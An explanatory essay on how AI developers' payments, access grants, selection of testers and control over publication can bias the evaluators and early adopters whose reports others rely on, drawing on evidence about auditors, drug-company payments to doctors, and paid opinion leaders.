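# How AI developers can shape the judgments of early adopters and evaluators

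## How a company can sway the people whose judgment others follow

Most people who buy, write about or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems never test one properly. They rely on reports from a small number of people who used a system early or examined it closely. Developers have dealings with many of those people. They pay some of them, let others use a model for free, decide who may try a new model before its release, and sometimes hire someone who tested the last one. People in medicine and accounting have argued for decades about whether such dealings change what the public hears, and what rules can do about it. The debate in AI is more recent and has less evidence to draw on.

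### Why a few people's word carries so far

Testing an AI system well takes time and money, and it requires information that the developer holds. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the companies building the most capable models keep the data, logs and model access to themselves, and so largely decide what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. A bank usually has to decide whether to use a model without that information. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Governments also rely on outside testers. NAAIMES (2026), a network of ten government members that works on AI testing, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced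 AI.

An early adopter is a person or organisation that uses a product before most others and whose experience others rely on. In AI, early adopters include creators, who review new models in videos or newsletters, and first customers, whose accounts of a new system other firms read before signing a contract. An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system and reports what it can do or how safe it is. Evaluators include people who make benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems), university researchers who study models, and safety evaluators, who check for risks such as a model helping with a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. A third-party evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer, even if the developer pays for its work.

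There are few safety evaluators. In a report to the OECD, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and two independent groups, METR and Apollo, as examples of its outside assessors. Developers have an open and respectable reason to involve such people. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists trust in the company's safety work as one aim of inviting outside experts. But because many people rely on these few evaluators, a developer that wins over a handful of them may also influence everyone who listens to them.

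### The routes of influence

A conflict of interest is a financial or other tie that could bias a judgment others rely on, whether or not it does. The term describes a person's situation, so saying that an evaluator has a conflict of interest is not an accusation.

Payment is the plainest tie. A developer may pay a creator for a video, fund a professor's laboratory or commission a safety test. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched more than ten thousand papers from the three main machine-learning conferences of 2015 to 2019. Roughly 15 to 20% of the papers with only academic authors thanked a company in their acknowledgements. Three papers in the whole collection carried an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. The counts are old, and an acknowledgement may stand for a large grant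 or a helpful conversation, so they tell us how common ties were and little about how much they mattered. (The best measurements of what payments do come from doctors and drug companies.)

Gifts influence people through reciprocity, the feeling that one owes something in return. In *All gifts large and small*, Katz, Caplan and Merz (2003) argue from social-science evidence that even gifts of negligible value can change recipients' behaviour in ways they do not always notice. If they are right, a rule that bans only large gifts can leave some of this influence in place.

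In-kind support is help other than money, such as free model use, computing credits or early access. It may work much like payment, even though it feels less like it. In *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, the psychologist Jason Dana points out that a doctor who receives a $100 anatomical model no longer has to buy one, and so has $100 more for golf. Free computing frees up money in a research budget in the same way. A provider can also stop its credits, which a funder usually can't do with a grant. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of African evaluation projects and international joint tests, therefore treats evaluators who run on charitable grants as controlling their own resources for the funded period, and those who run on a provider's credits as only partly in control.

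A developer that can withdraw access to its models may sway people it could not sway with money, because anyone who studies the models needs that access. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that dependence on industry infrastructure compromises findings even without censorship. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the same pressure on professional assessors, who have to stay on good terms with a developer to see its next model. Creators whose income depends on publishing the first review face much the same pressure. It is hard to measure how often anyone softens a finding for this reason, because there is usually no record of the criticism they left out.

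The hope of future work can also sway evaluators. Hagendorff and Meding count job offers and consulting work among the sources of industry bias. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors, so the company a young safety researcher is testing may also be their most likely next employer. Evaluation firms also hope the company will hire them again next year.

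A developer can also choose who judges its models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for an early look at the company's next models, and the company chose which applicants would test them.

Even if a test is fully independent, a developer can still undermine it afterward by controlling what is published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside a developer, describes a range of possible terms, from telling the public nothing, to disclosing only that a review took place, to publishing a detailed report. It recommends that the evaluator keep editorial control, that the developer have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that the evaluator tell readers when a redaction matters to the conclusions.

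### Influence and selection

With most of these routes, a tie to the company may change what someone concludes (influence), or the company may pick people who already agree with it (selection), in which case no one's mind changes.

A developer can choose sympathetic testers without meaning to. If it needs them in a hurry, it will ask people it knows and whose work it respects, and the people who apply for early access are presumably keen on the product. Kalkar and colleagues report that evaluators and developers' employees often share friends, professional circles and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk. Although no one arranged this, a panel drawn from such a circle may overlook whatever the whole circle overlooks.

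If creators who receive early access praise new models more than other creators do, the access may have made them more favorable, or the company may have chosen creators who already were. Comparing the two groups cannot show which happened. That requires judgments from before and after the creators' tie to the company began, or an experiment in which someone other than the company or the creator decides who gets the tie. The difference also matters for remedies, because urging creators to be sincere won't help if the company chose people who already sincerely liked its models.

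### Why nobody needs to be corrupt

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 working auditors, the accountants who check companies' books, five hard cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the second. Selection cannot explain the gap, because the experimenters assigned the roles, and neither can financial gain, because the clients were hypothetical. The gap appeared even though the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias". The eight-point effect is modest, but it took only a line of text to produce. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, though the difference was not statistically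 significant.

A second experiment, with 112 volunteers, examined people's private beliefs further. Buyers and sellers, each assisted by an agent, negotiated the price of a company. Each agent also gave the experimenters a confidential valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's figure. The panel valued the company at $14 million, while the sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents estimated that their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

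In that experiment, agents on a flat fee were not measurably less biased than agents whose pay rose with the client's success, and Moore and colleagues conclude that allegiance to a client biased agents more than money did. I would conclude only that allegiance is enough by itself to cause bias, since 56 agents across six conditions are too few to rule out that money adds to it.

Whether people take a side before or after seeing the evidence seems to matter too. Dana describes bargaining experiments in which George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave volunteers the papers from a real lawsuit and made each one plaintiff or defendant. Before bargaining, each side predicted what a neutral judge would award, and earned money for an accurate guess. Plaintiffs predicted substantially more than defendants. When the experimenters assigned the roles only after everyone had read the papers,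 many more pairs reached a settlement. The bias apparently forms while people are reading the evidence, which is a reason to worry most about ties that exist before a test begins.

People unintentionally weigh evidence in favour of the conclusion that suits them, a tendency psychologists call self-serving bias. *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) attributes this to self-interest acting automatically and often unconsciously, while professional duty requires slower, deliberate thought. The paper adds that auditors know the client's managers and staff, whom a bad report would hurt, but not the investors whom an honest report would protect. An AI evaluator who has spent three weeks trading messages with a developer's engineers is in a similar position. That evaluator may look for a bug in the test after a worrying result but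 not after a reassuring one.

People are poor judges of their own bias. In a survey of medical residents that Dana cites, 61% said that drug promotions did not influence their own practice, but only 16% believed the same of other physicians. Teaching people about the bias mostly helped them see it in their opponents. An evaluator's sincere claim to be independent is therefore weak evidence that they are.

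Much of this evidence comes from laboratories, though, and Moore and colleagues concede that none of their participants faced punishment for fraud. A professional evaluator risks their reputation if a glowing report is publicly shown to be wrong. Only evidence from real markets can settle whether that risk is enough to cancel the bias.

### What praise is worth

A hypothetical example provides a baseline for measuring how much an evaluator's bias harms readers. Of 200 new products, half are good, but readers can't tell which. An independent evaluator praises 90% of the good products and 20% of the bad ones. Of the 110 products praised, 90 are good, so a praised product has about an 82% chance of being good.

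Suppose half of all products are good, and ties to a company raise an evaluator's rate of praise to 95% for good products and 60% for bad ones. Praise then increases the chance that a product is good from 50% to only 61%. The evaluator still favors good products over bad ones and may sincerely believe all of the praise.

Suppose instead that the company hires two evaluators who have no ties to it and whose errors are independent, and publishes one favourable report if it gets any. A good product goes without praise only if both evaluators miss its quality, which happens 1% of the time (10% of 10%). A bad product goes without praise 64% of the time (80% of 80%), so the company has a favourable report to publish in the other 36% of cases. A praised product is then good 73% of the time (99 in 135). With five evaluators, that figure falls to 60%, which is lower than for the evaluator with ties,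 even though all five did honest work.

| What the reader sees | Praise if the product is good | Praise if it is bad | Chance it is good, given praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report of one independent evaluator | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| The report of one evaluator with ties | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| A favourable report, from two independent evaluators | 99% | 36% | 73% |
| A favourable report, from five independent evaluators | almost 100% | 67% | 60% |

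Nearly all the damage comes from the praise that bad products receive. If ties raised only the rate of praise for good products, to 95%, praise would be a slightly more reliable sign of quality than before. A tie could also help by giving evaluators better information, which is the legitimate argument for letting them get close to developers. If inside access cut the rate of praise for bad products from 20% to 10%, a praised product would have a 90% chance of being good.

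A reader who knows of the tie ends up at 61% whether the company influenced a strict evaluator to be more lenient or selected one who was already lenient. A reader who doesn't know of the tie will stay at 82%.

### Disclosure rules and firewall rules

A disclosure rule lets a tie continue but requires someone to make it known. Such rules work best for payments, gifts and in-kind support, because these leave records. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark of business AI systems, has an unusually full disclosure. Its authors state that they all work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems itself. They add that Iterate.ai paid the $245.99 it cost to run the models, and that no vendor supplied credits, discounts, free use or early access, or saw the manuscript beforehand.

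Disclosure could also help with how a company selects evaluators and controls publication, if the company has to reveal how many evaluators it hired and what happened to each report. A reader who knows a second report exists can ask for it. Disclosure does much less about evaluators' hopes of future work, since nobody can list a job they haven't yet received, or about threats to withdraw access, which the company may never state.

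Even with full disclosure, readers can't adjust from 82% to 61% unless they know how much the tie influenced the evaluator. Dana points out that a patient who learns of a doctor's financial interest can't tell whether the advice is wrong. Disclosure also doesn't restore lost warnings. In the example, the independent evaluator withholds praise from 80 of the 100 bad products, while the evaluator with ties withholds it from only 40.

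A firewall rule stops a company from paying, choosing, editing or rewarding the people who judge its product. Moore and Loewenstein think that eliminating conflicts of interest wherever possible should be the first line of defence. One way to separate payment from the company is pooled funding, in which several developers contribute money and a body that no single developer controls pays the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, start such a fund. If the body that pays the evaluators also assigns them, the company can't choose who judges its product. Other rules can ban gifts, give evaluators control of the final text by contract, and make them wait before joining the developer, so that the hope of a job influences them less.

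Access is harder to protect from the developer's influence than funding, because the developer owns the model. A rule would have to require the company to give evaluators access and to maintain it after a bad report. Independent funding also does not prevent evaluators from sharing the developer's outlook, because a neutral body that draws them from the same small pool will often appoint the people the developer would have chosen.

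## Drug-company payments and what doctors prescribe

Prescribing records can show whether the bias that psychologists produce in laboratories also appears in a real market. Since August 2013, American drug companies have had to record what they give doctors, and a federal database called Open Payments makes the records public. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, publishes what each doctor prescribes under its drug plan, Part D. Researchers can match the two to see whether a doctor who accepted a meal from a company prescribes more of that company's drug.

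Lunch is a good example of a drug-company payment because most payments come with detailing, the industry's term for visits in which sales staff tell doctors about a drug, often over a meal.

### What the payment records show

*Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) covers 279,669 doctors and four brand-name drugs. Between August and December 2013, the doctors received 63,524 payments connected with these drugs, so at least three-quarters of them received none. Meals made up 95% of the payments and cost less than $20 on average.

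Doctors who had accepted a single meal prescribed more of the promoted drug than doctors who had accepted none. DeJong and colleagues adjusted for specialty, practice setting and how much each doctor prescribed overall, and they report the difference as an odds ratio. The odds are the chance that a prescription is for the promoted drug divided by the chance that it is for a rival in the same class, and a ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high. The last column below converts each ratio into a rough share of prescriptions by applying it to the average for all the doctors.

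| Promoted drug | Average share of its class | Odds ratio after one meal | Rough share after one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

The ratio for desvenlafaxine looks large partly because very few doctors prescribed it. Doctors who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed even more of the promoted drugs. But the prescribing figures cover all of 2013 and the payment records begin only in August, which means much of the prescribing came before the meals that might explain it. DeJong and colleagues call their result an association, not cause and effect. The industry's trade group, PhRMA, disputed the implication that companies were manipulating doctors, according to Fortune's *A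 Cheap Lunch From a Pharma Rep Can Influence Doctors’ Prescriptions* (2016).

Other researchers repeatedly found the same association. In *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. In 89 of the analyses, payments were associated with more prescribing of the company's drug, more branded prescribing or higher costs. The other 12 showed no clear link, and none of the 101 showed a negative one. Thirty studies had only positive results, and six had both positive and unclear results.

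Aaron Mitchell, the oncologist who led the review, said in Healio's *Pharmaceutical payments, increased prescribing go hand in hand* (2020), "Accepting gifts from industry changes our prescribing and makes us worse doctors." The review supports his first claim better than his second, because it dealt with what doctors prescribed and what it cost, and an expensive prescription is not always a bad one.

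Mitchell and colleagues argue that payments affect prescribing because prescribing rose after payment in nine studies and was higher among doctors who received more in 25. The second pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because salespeople have good reason to bring more lunches to doctors who are already warming to a drug. Mitchell and colleagues also judged 21 of the 36 studies to be at serious risk of bias, and studies with a similar flaw can agree with one another and all be wrong.

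### Companies choose whom to pay

Drug companies' sales forces keep databases on what each doctor prescribes and how earlier visits went, and they direct their visits and lunches to doctors from whom they expect a return. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, found that doctors whom a company would later pay already accounted for 9% more monthly drug spending than doctors whom it never paid. Simply comparing paid and unpaid doctors would wrongly attribute this existing difference to the payments.

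*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* suggests how large the error can be. It covered 102,590 doctors and matched those who received insulin payments in 2016 with similar doctors who did not. In 2017 the paid doctors averaged 57.8 more insulin claims than the unpaid doctors. When the study instead compared how much each doctor's claims had changed since 2016, the difference was only 2.4. The first figure includes the effect of whatever made these doctors attractive to the companies, and the second leaves out anything that payments had already done by 2016, so neither is the true effect. The first is 24 times the second, and most studies of the subject report something closer to the first.

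*Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* accepts that companies may seek out doctors who already prescribe expensive drugs, but argues that gifts would still help maintain the habit. This assumes that gifts affect prescribing, which is the point in dispute. The Health Care Blog's *Are Doctors Bribed by Pharma?* (2018) fairly complains that researchers in this field disclaim cause and effect and then imply it anyway.

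Targeting can also hide the effect of payments. In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024) studied heart specialists and two heavily promoted statins, the cholesterol drugs Lipitor and Crestor. In their raw data for 2011, each brand averaged 3.32% of the relevant prescriptions among specialists who had eaten with its maker and 3.62% among those who had not. They found that the companies had mostly fed doctors who would otherwise have prescribed less than average, and that the meals had raised these doctors' prescribing to roughly the same level as everyone else's. The same could happen with reviewers of AI systems. If a developer courts sceptics and they end up about as favourable as other reviewers, comparing the two groups will not reveal the effect.

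Newer work on Open Payments has more data but much the same difficulty. Since 2021, companies have also had to report what they give nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*. The 2026 review *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* covers ten American studies with about 1.9 million prescriber records in total. However, the studies used the same national sources for overlapping years, so many prescribers appear several times and the ten results provide less evidence than ten independent ones would. *Unsolicited Patient Complaints and Industry Payments for US Physicians* (2025) examines what patients think of their doctors instead of what doctors prescribe, but acknowledges that its observational design still can't establish cause.

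### Before and after the first payment

Carey and colleagues dealt with targeting by comparing doctors with themselves. They followed 574 drugs month by month from 2013 to 2015, using the prescriptions of a fifth of all Part D patients. For each doctor and drug, they measured how prescribing in the months around the first recorded payment differed from that doctor's usual level. They then subtracted the change over the same months among doctors whom the company never paid in connection with that drug. These comparisons removed the effects of a doctor's long-standing preference for the drug and of anything that raised its sales everywhere, such as a television campaign.

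The method would still fail if companies picked doctors whose prescribing was already rising. Carey and colleagues found that prescribing by the paid doctors and the comparison group followed parallel trends for the twelve months before the payment, then diverged in the month it was made. Over the following year, the paid doctors had 1.8% more patients on the drug, and spending on it rose by 7.6%, or about $18 a month on an average of $230. Spending rose more than patient numbers because the effect came mainly from the more expensive drugs. Sales visits might still have coincided with doctors' new interest in a drug, but that would explain the results only if the timing matched to the month across hundreds of products.

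These numbers are much smaller than the odds ratios suggested, and they reflect more than one lunch, since a doctor who accepted a first payment received an average of 2.8 payments over the year, including the first. Even so, in a calculation they call speculative, Carey and colleagues estimated that a year of visits to one doctor cost a company $596 and brought in $3,051, before counting any effect on the doctor's colleagues who took no payments.

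Small payments increased spending about as much as large ones. Carey and colleagues found that payments of $20 or less raised spending by $11 a month in the first half-year, compared with $12 for payments of all sizes. Some states ban gifts above a set value, but such a ban would leave nearly all of this effect in place.

Carey and colleagues then looked for two kinds of harm to patients. When five major drugs lost their patents during the study, paid doctors moved their patients from the brand to the cheaper generic just as quickly as unpaid doctors did. The researchers also scored every drug in three classes on one clinical measure per class, such as how far a statin lowers cholesterol, and found that paid doctors did not shift towards weaker drugs. The data rule out an average fall in effectiveness of more than 0.007 standard deviations, a negligible amount.

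The second result is more persuasive than the first. By the time the generics arrived, companies had cut their payments sharply, in most cases almost to zero, and pharmacists can often swap a brand for its generic without asking the doctor. So the patent test shows that past payments don't create lasting loyalty, but it is weak evidence about the effect of payments that are still coming. Carey and colleagues also cite earlier work by Engelberg, Parsons and Tefft, who used doctors' distance from a company's headquarters to predict which of them got paid, and found that payments did shift doctors from generics to brands. The effectiveness scores are also limited, because each drug gets one score for all patients. If a doctor gave a good drug to the wrong patient, or to someone who needed no drug, the prescription would still score well.

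### Statins and the hospital down the road

A before-and-after comparison measures what happens when payments start, so it can miss the effect of long-standing relationships, which a ban would also end. Grennan and colleagues therefore looked for doctors who received fewer drug-company meals for reasons unrelated to their own prescribing habits.

In 2011 and 2012, some teaching hospitals had strict rules against drug-company gifts and others had loose ones. Where a strict hospital employed many of the local specialists, a company had fewer doctors to visit and less reason to send sales staff to the area. Independent heart specialists nearby then got fewer lunches too, even though the rules did not cover them. Grennan and colleagues used the strictness of nearby hospitals to predict which specialists would get company meals, and compared the prescribing of about 12,000 specialists on that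 basis.

On average, a relationship that included meals raised a doctor's prescribing of the promoted statin by about a third. The increase was 54% among doctors the companies fed. It would have been about 8% among those they didn't feed, and for most of these doctors Grennan and colleagues could not distinguish the effect from zero. The companies seem to have known which doctors to visit. Meals brought in about $2,400 of extra profit from the median doctor who received them, while feeding the median doctor who didn't would have lost the company about $1,200.

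That complicates the distinction between influence and selection, because the companies selected doctors who did not yet prescribe much of the drug but were easy to persuade. When companies target payments this way, averages across the whole profession understate the effect of payments.

The estimate of a third is uncertain, with a standard error more than two-fifths of its size. The method also assumes that towns with strict hospitals don't differ in other ways that affect prescribing, and the result holds only when the researchers compare doctors in similar local markets. *Physician-Industry Interactions* (Chatterji, Grennan and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same research, put the effect at 73%. Other estimates fall between a third and the figure from Carey and colleagues. Shapiro found an effect of about 14% for visits promoting an antipsychotic, and Agha and Zeltzer found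 about 10% for small payments promoting blood thinners. These studies cover different drugs and years, and some measure the effect of one more visit while others measure the effect of a whole relationship. The evidence that promotion increases prescribing is secure, but the size of the increase depends on the drug.

The meals raised drug spending considerably, because the two brands cost patients about seven times as much as generic statins. Grennan and colleagues estimate that banning meals would have cut use of the two brands by 19% and use of all statins by 5%. The 19% is less than a third because both companies often bought meals for the same doctor, and the effects partly cancelled out. They calculate that about two-fifths of the extra branded prescriptions replaced a cheaper generic, while the rest went to patients who would otherwise have taken no statin. Penn LDI's *Why Your Doctor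 Shouldn’t Accept That Sandwich*, which summarises the 2018 version of the paper, where the estimated effect was larger, puts the added spending at $67 million in 2011.

Whether patients gained depends on how much good the additional statins did. Economists usually infer a drug's value to people from their choices at a given price. If doctors and patients make sound choices about statins, the meals did harm, because patients and insurers lost about 20 cents per patient more than the companies gained. But if people undervalue a month of statins by more than $225, Grennan and colleagues calculate that patients gain, even after counting what insurers pay.

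Grennan and colleagues then use a large clinical trial to estimate what a statin is actually worth to patients. Older patients who took one consistently for five years gained about 0.69 years of life. After allowing for patients who stop taking their pills, they value a month's supply at $516, which implies that people undervalued it by $368. By these estimates, the meals helped patients. The 2018 paper had concluded that payments lowered total welfare unless they conveyed enough information or brought clinical gains that doctors' choices did not reflect. The later paper puts a value on those gains, and its conclusion about patients depends on that value.

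The trial patients were British, over 60, and already had arterial disease or diabetes. Grennan and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds if at least 61% of the Medicare patients would benefit as much as the people in the trial, which seems plausible for heart specialists' patients. A more serious limitation is that the calculation compares meals only with no meals, and not with a campaign for generic statins, which might have done the same good for far less money. Grennan and colleagues call promoting brands an expensive way to get more people onto the drug.

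### Information or influence

Defenders of doctors' ties to drug companies have a better case than critics usually allow. Medicine can be very slow to adopt treatments that work. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* (Medlinskiene, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2021) cites an average of 17 years for a proven treatment to become routine. Grennan and colleagues list beta blockers for heart disease and medication for HIV among the treatments that patients get too little of. Busy doctors can't read every trial, and the company that makes a drug has the knowledge and the motive to tell them about it. If a salesperson gets a meeting by bringing lunch, and a patient who needed a statin is prescribed one as a result, it is hard to see who has been wronged. A doctor who prescribes more of a drug after such a visit may simply have learned more about it.

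The statin evidence fits this account fairly well. The meals led doctors who had been prescribing fewer statins than their colleagues to prescribe more, and even with the meals, the country was using too few statins by cardiologists' guidelines. This case is evidence against the claim that payments always harm patients.

Other findings fit badly with the idea that sales visits teach doctors which drugs work best. If they did, the drugs doctors chose should have become more effective on average, but Carey and colleagues found no meaningful rise or fall in effectiveness. The effect on patient numbers also wore off after about nine months. That looks more like an advertisement wearing off than like doctors having learned that one drug is better than another, although people do forget facts. And a doctor who switches a patient from a generic statin to a brand that costs seven times as much has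 usually learned nothing that helps the patient.

Carey and colleagues cite Narayanan and others (2005), who found that marketing to doctors mainly informs them for the first 6 to 14 months after a drug's launch and mainly persuades them afterwards. If so, early adopters have the most to learn from a company. *Factors affecting the uptake of new medicines* (Lublóy, 2014) reviewed 35 studies of who prescribes new drugs first. Heavy exposure to marketing was among the best predictors, and so were a strong commitment to science and frequent conversation with colleagues. Early adopters are hard to study because the doctors who hear most from companies are often the ones who would have learned about a new drug anyway.

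These studies also don't separate the effect of the meal from the effect of the conversation. Open Payments records meals and fees, so a visit at which nobody ate doesn't appear in it. Researchers therefore treat the meal as a marker for the whole encounter. Grennan and colleagues found that the price of the meal made no meaningful difference, which suggests that doctors are not trading prescriptions for the meal's dollar value. The finding doesn't show whether the same visit without food would have influenced prescribing as much. If it would have, banning meals but allowing visits would change little, for better or worse.

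Whether patients benefit depends mostly on whether the drug that earns the company money is also one they get too little of, as was the case with statins. By contrast, *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* examined expensive drugs with little or no proven advantage over those already on sale. Among 667,278 doctors, those who took industry money were more likely to prescribe them. The doubts about targeting apply to this finding too, but it shows where companies were spending. Purdue's promotion of the opioid OxyContin is the worst case, and Grennan and colleagues cite evidence that its effects were devastating. Makers of generic statins did not buy doctors meals, even though promoting these drugs might have helped many patients.

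Grennan and colleagues suggest that a rule could allow meals only for drugs that doctors prescribe too little, but they admit that it would be much harder to administer than a general ban. Someone would have to decide how much prescribing is enough for each drug, and the companies could gain or lose a great deal of money from those decisions.

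## Paid opinion leaders and the colleagues who follow them

Most payments from drug companies to American doctors are lunches, but companies spend most of the money on large payments to a small number of doctors, as Agha and Zeltzer (2022) point out in *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*. From 2014 to 2016, payments above $1,000 made up 3% of all payments but nearly 80% of the $6.5 billion total. Many of the recipients are key opinion leaders, respected doctors whom companies pay to speak or advise because colleagues follow their views. If colleagues do follow them, a fee to one doctor also changes what other doctors prescribe.

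### How companies find and pay opinion leaders

A drug company first has to find out whom doctors listen to, and a "cottage industry" of consulting firms sells this information, according to *Harikesh Nair* (2010), a Stanford GSB article about the marketing researcher of that name. Fame is a poor guide, because a doctor in Palo Alto may care little what a celebrated specialist in Manhattan thinks and rely on a close associate in the same town. One large drug company therefore surveyed 1,500 doctors and asked which colleagues influenced them. More than 92% named only one. The typical opinion leader was a specialist at a university hospital who did research and had published seven papers.

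About 95% of the doctors learned what their opinion leader thought through personal contact, often at conferences or in hospitals, and only 32% through the leader's articles. That helps explain why companies pay opinion leaders to talk. American payment records list speaking and teaching fees separately from consulting fees, which pay for advice on a particular product, usually under a written agreement. Payments of each kind average over $2,200 for the drugs that Agha and Zeltzer studied, and most recipients are paid repeatedly.

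According to Stanford GSB, drug companies spend about 24% of their marketing budgets on opinion-leader activities, and the 15 largest spend 32%, though much of that pays for sales visits to the doctors who are opinion leaders. Companies make more of these visits when a rival drug appears or new treatment guidelines come out, which is when other doctors are most likely to look for advice.

### An antibiotic in four towns

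The best-known evidence that doctors copy one another comes from a study that grew out of advertising research. In the 1950s Pfizer wanted to know whether to keep advertising a new drug in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Sociologists at Columbia University turned the question into a study of how a new antibiotic, tetracycline, spread among doctors in four small Illinois cities. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel published the first results in 1957. Their interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues they went to for advice and up to three with whom they discussed their work. The team also searched prescription records to find when each of 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. The study became a standard example of social contagion, in which people take up something new because others around them have.

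Doctors who know each other may also change at the same time without copying each other, because they are alike or because the same salesperson visited them all. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, recall the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain. Earlier researchers who reused the Illinois records had mostly assumed contagion and asked what kind it was. For instance, Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, tested whether doctors followed the colleagues they talked to or rivals who held a similar position in the network.

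In tetracycline's first year, Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States and placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* alone. When interviewers asked doctors what had originally influenced them to adopt the drug, 57% credited a salesperson and 7% a colleague.

Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the pages of tetracycline advertising in three medical magazines and added the counts to the Illinois records. They then estimated each doctor's chance of adopting the drug in each of 17 months. Without the advertising figures, a doctor whose colleagues had all adopted the drug had two to three times the odds of adopting it as a doctor none of whose colleagues had. Once they included Lederle's advertising, none of their four measures of colleagues' influence differed detectably from zero.

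The doctors may still have influenced one another. The advertising figure was the same for every doctor in a given month and rose over much the same period as adoption, so the records made it hard to separate the effect of advertising from that of colleagues. The four corrected estimates also varied, and in the highest, doctors whose colleagues had all adopted the drug still had 1.7 times the odds of adopting it. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that their model could miss the influence of colleagues if advertising makes doctors aware of a drug and colleagues then help them decide. The doctors' own accounts fit that sequence, since 28% named a colleague as their last source of information before adopting and only 5% named a salesperson. A later reanalysis of the same records disputed the finding about marketing and again detected an effect of doctors' networks. The Illinois study therefore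 can't settle whether doctors copy each other, but it shows that the effect of a sales campaign can easily be mistaken for word of mouth.

### Following a specialist

Later researchers had better marketing records and still found that colleagues influenced adoption. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011), which Van den Bulte co-wrote, detected contagion in the spread of a new drug after accounting for marketing. The strength of the contagion depended on how far doctors saw themselves as opinion leaders and on how much their colleagues prescribed. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, also found that both marketing and contagion affected adoption. It estimated the social multiplier of marketing, the additional effect that comes through other doctors, at about 11%.

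Nair worked with Puneet Manchanda and Tulikaa Bhatia on the company survey of 1,500 doctors. The doctors had named the people they followed, so the researchers did not have to guess who influenced whom. They added the company's records of its sales visits and each doctor's prescriptions for a serious chronic disease. New treatment guidelines created a natural experiment by giving ordinary doctors more reason to watch what their specialist did. The researchers found that opinion leaders' prescribing influenced the doctors who followed them.

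Stanford GSB reports that marketing to opinion leaders raised revenue by an average of 18% more than marketing to other doctors. The difference varied with the drug and how long it had been on sale. Some analysts had claimed that an opinion leader's followers add 80% or even 100% to what the leader prescribes, estimates that Nair called "a bit naïve". Simple comparisons tend to exaggerate the effect because a leader and a follower often respond to the same news.

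Donohue, Guclu and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of peer networks on physician adoption of new drugs*, studied 11,958 Pennsylvania doctors and three new drugs, for blood clots, diabetes and high blood pressure. They linked doctors who shared patients, a medical group, a hospital or a period of training. They counted a doctor as an adopter of a drug after a minimum number of prescriptions, between 7 and 13 depending on the drug, within 15 months of its launch.

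To separate influence from similarity, Donohue and colleagues predicted how many of a doctor's colleagues would adopt a drug from the colleagues' age, sex, location and other traits. They reasoned that a colleague's age should affect what a doctor prescribes only through what the colleague prescribes. When adoption among colleagues who shared patients rose by 10 percentage points, a doctor's chance of adopting rose by 5.9 points for the blood-clot drug, 8.3 for the diabetes drug and 7.8 for the blood-pressure drug. The effect of sharing a hospital was smaller and statistically uncertain, and the method could not give reliable estimates for shared medical groups or training.

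These are large effects, but Donohue and colleagues had no data on drug promotion. They think this is unlikely to have biased their results, but it could have if companies sent more sales staff to places with many doctors of an age or type that tends to adopt early, because all doctors there would then have received more visits. One of their statistical checks also indicated a possible problem with the blood-clot drug results. Arnold, Koetsenruijter and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of physician networks on prescribing a new ingredient combination*, studied 8,370 German doctors and a new heart-failure drug, also without marketing data, and found a modest association. Doctors with more than ten links to earlier prescribers were 7 percentage points more likely to prescribe the drug than doctors with five or fewer.

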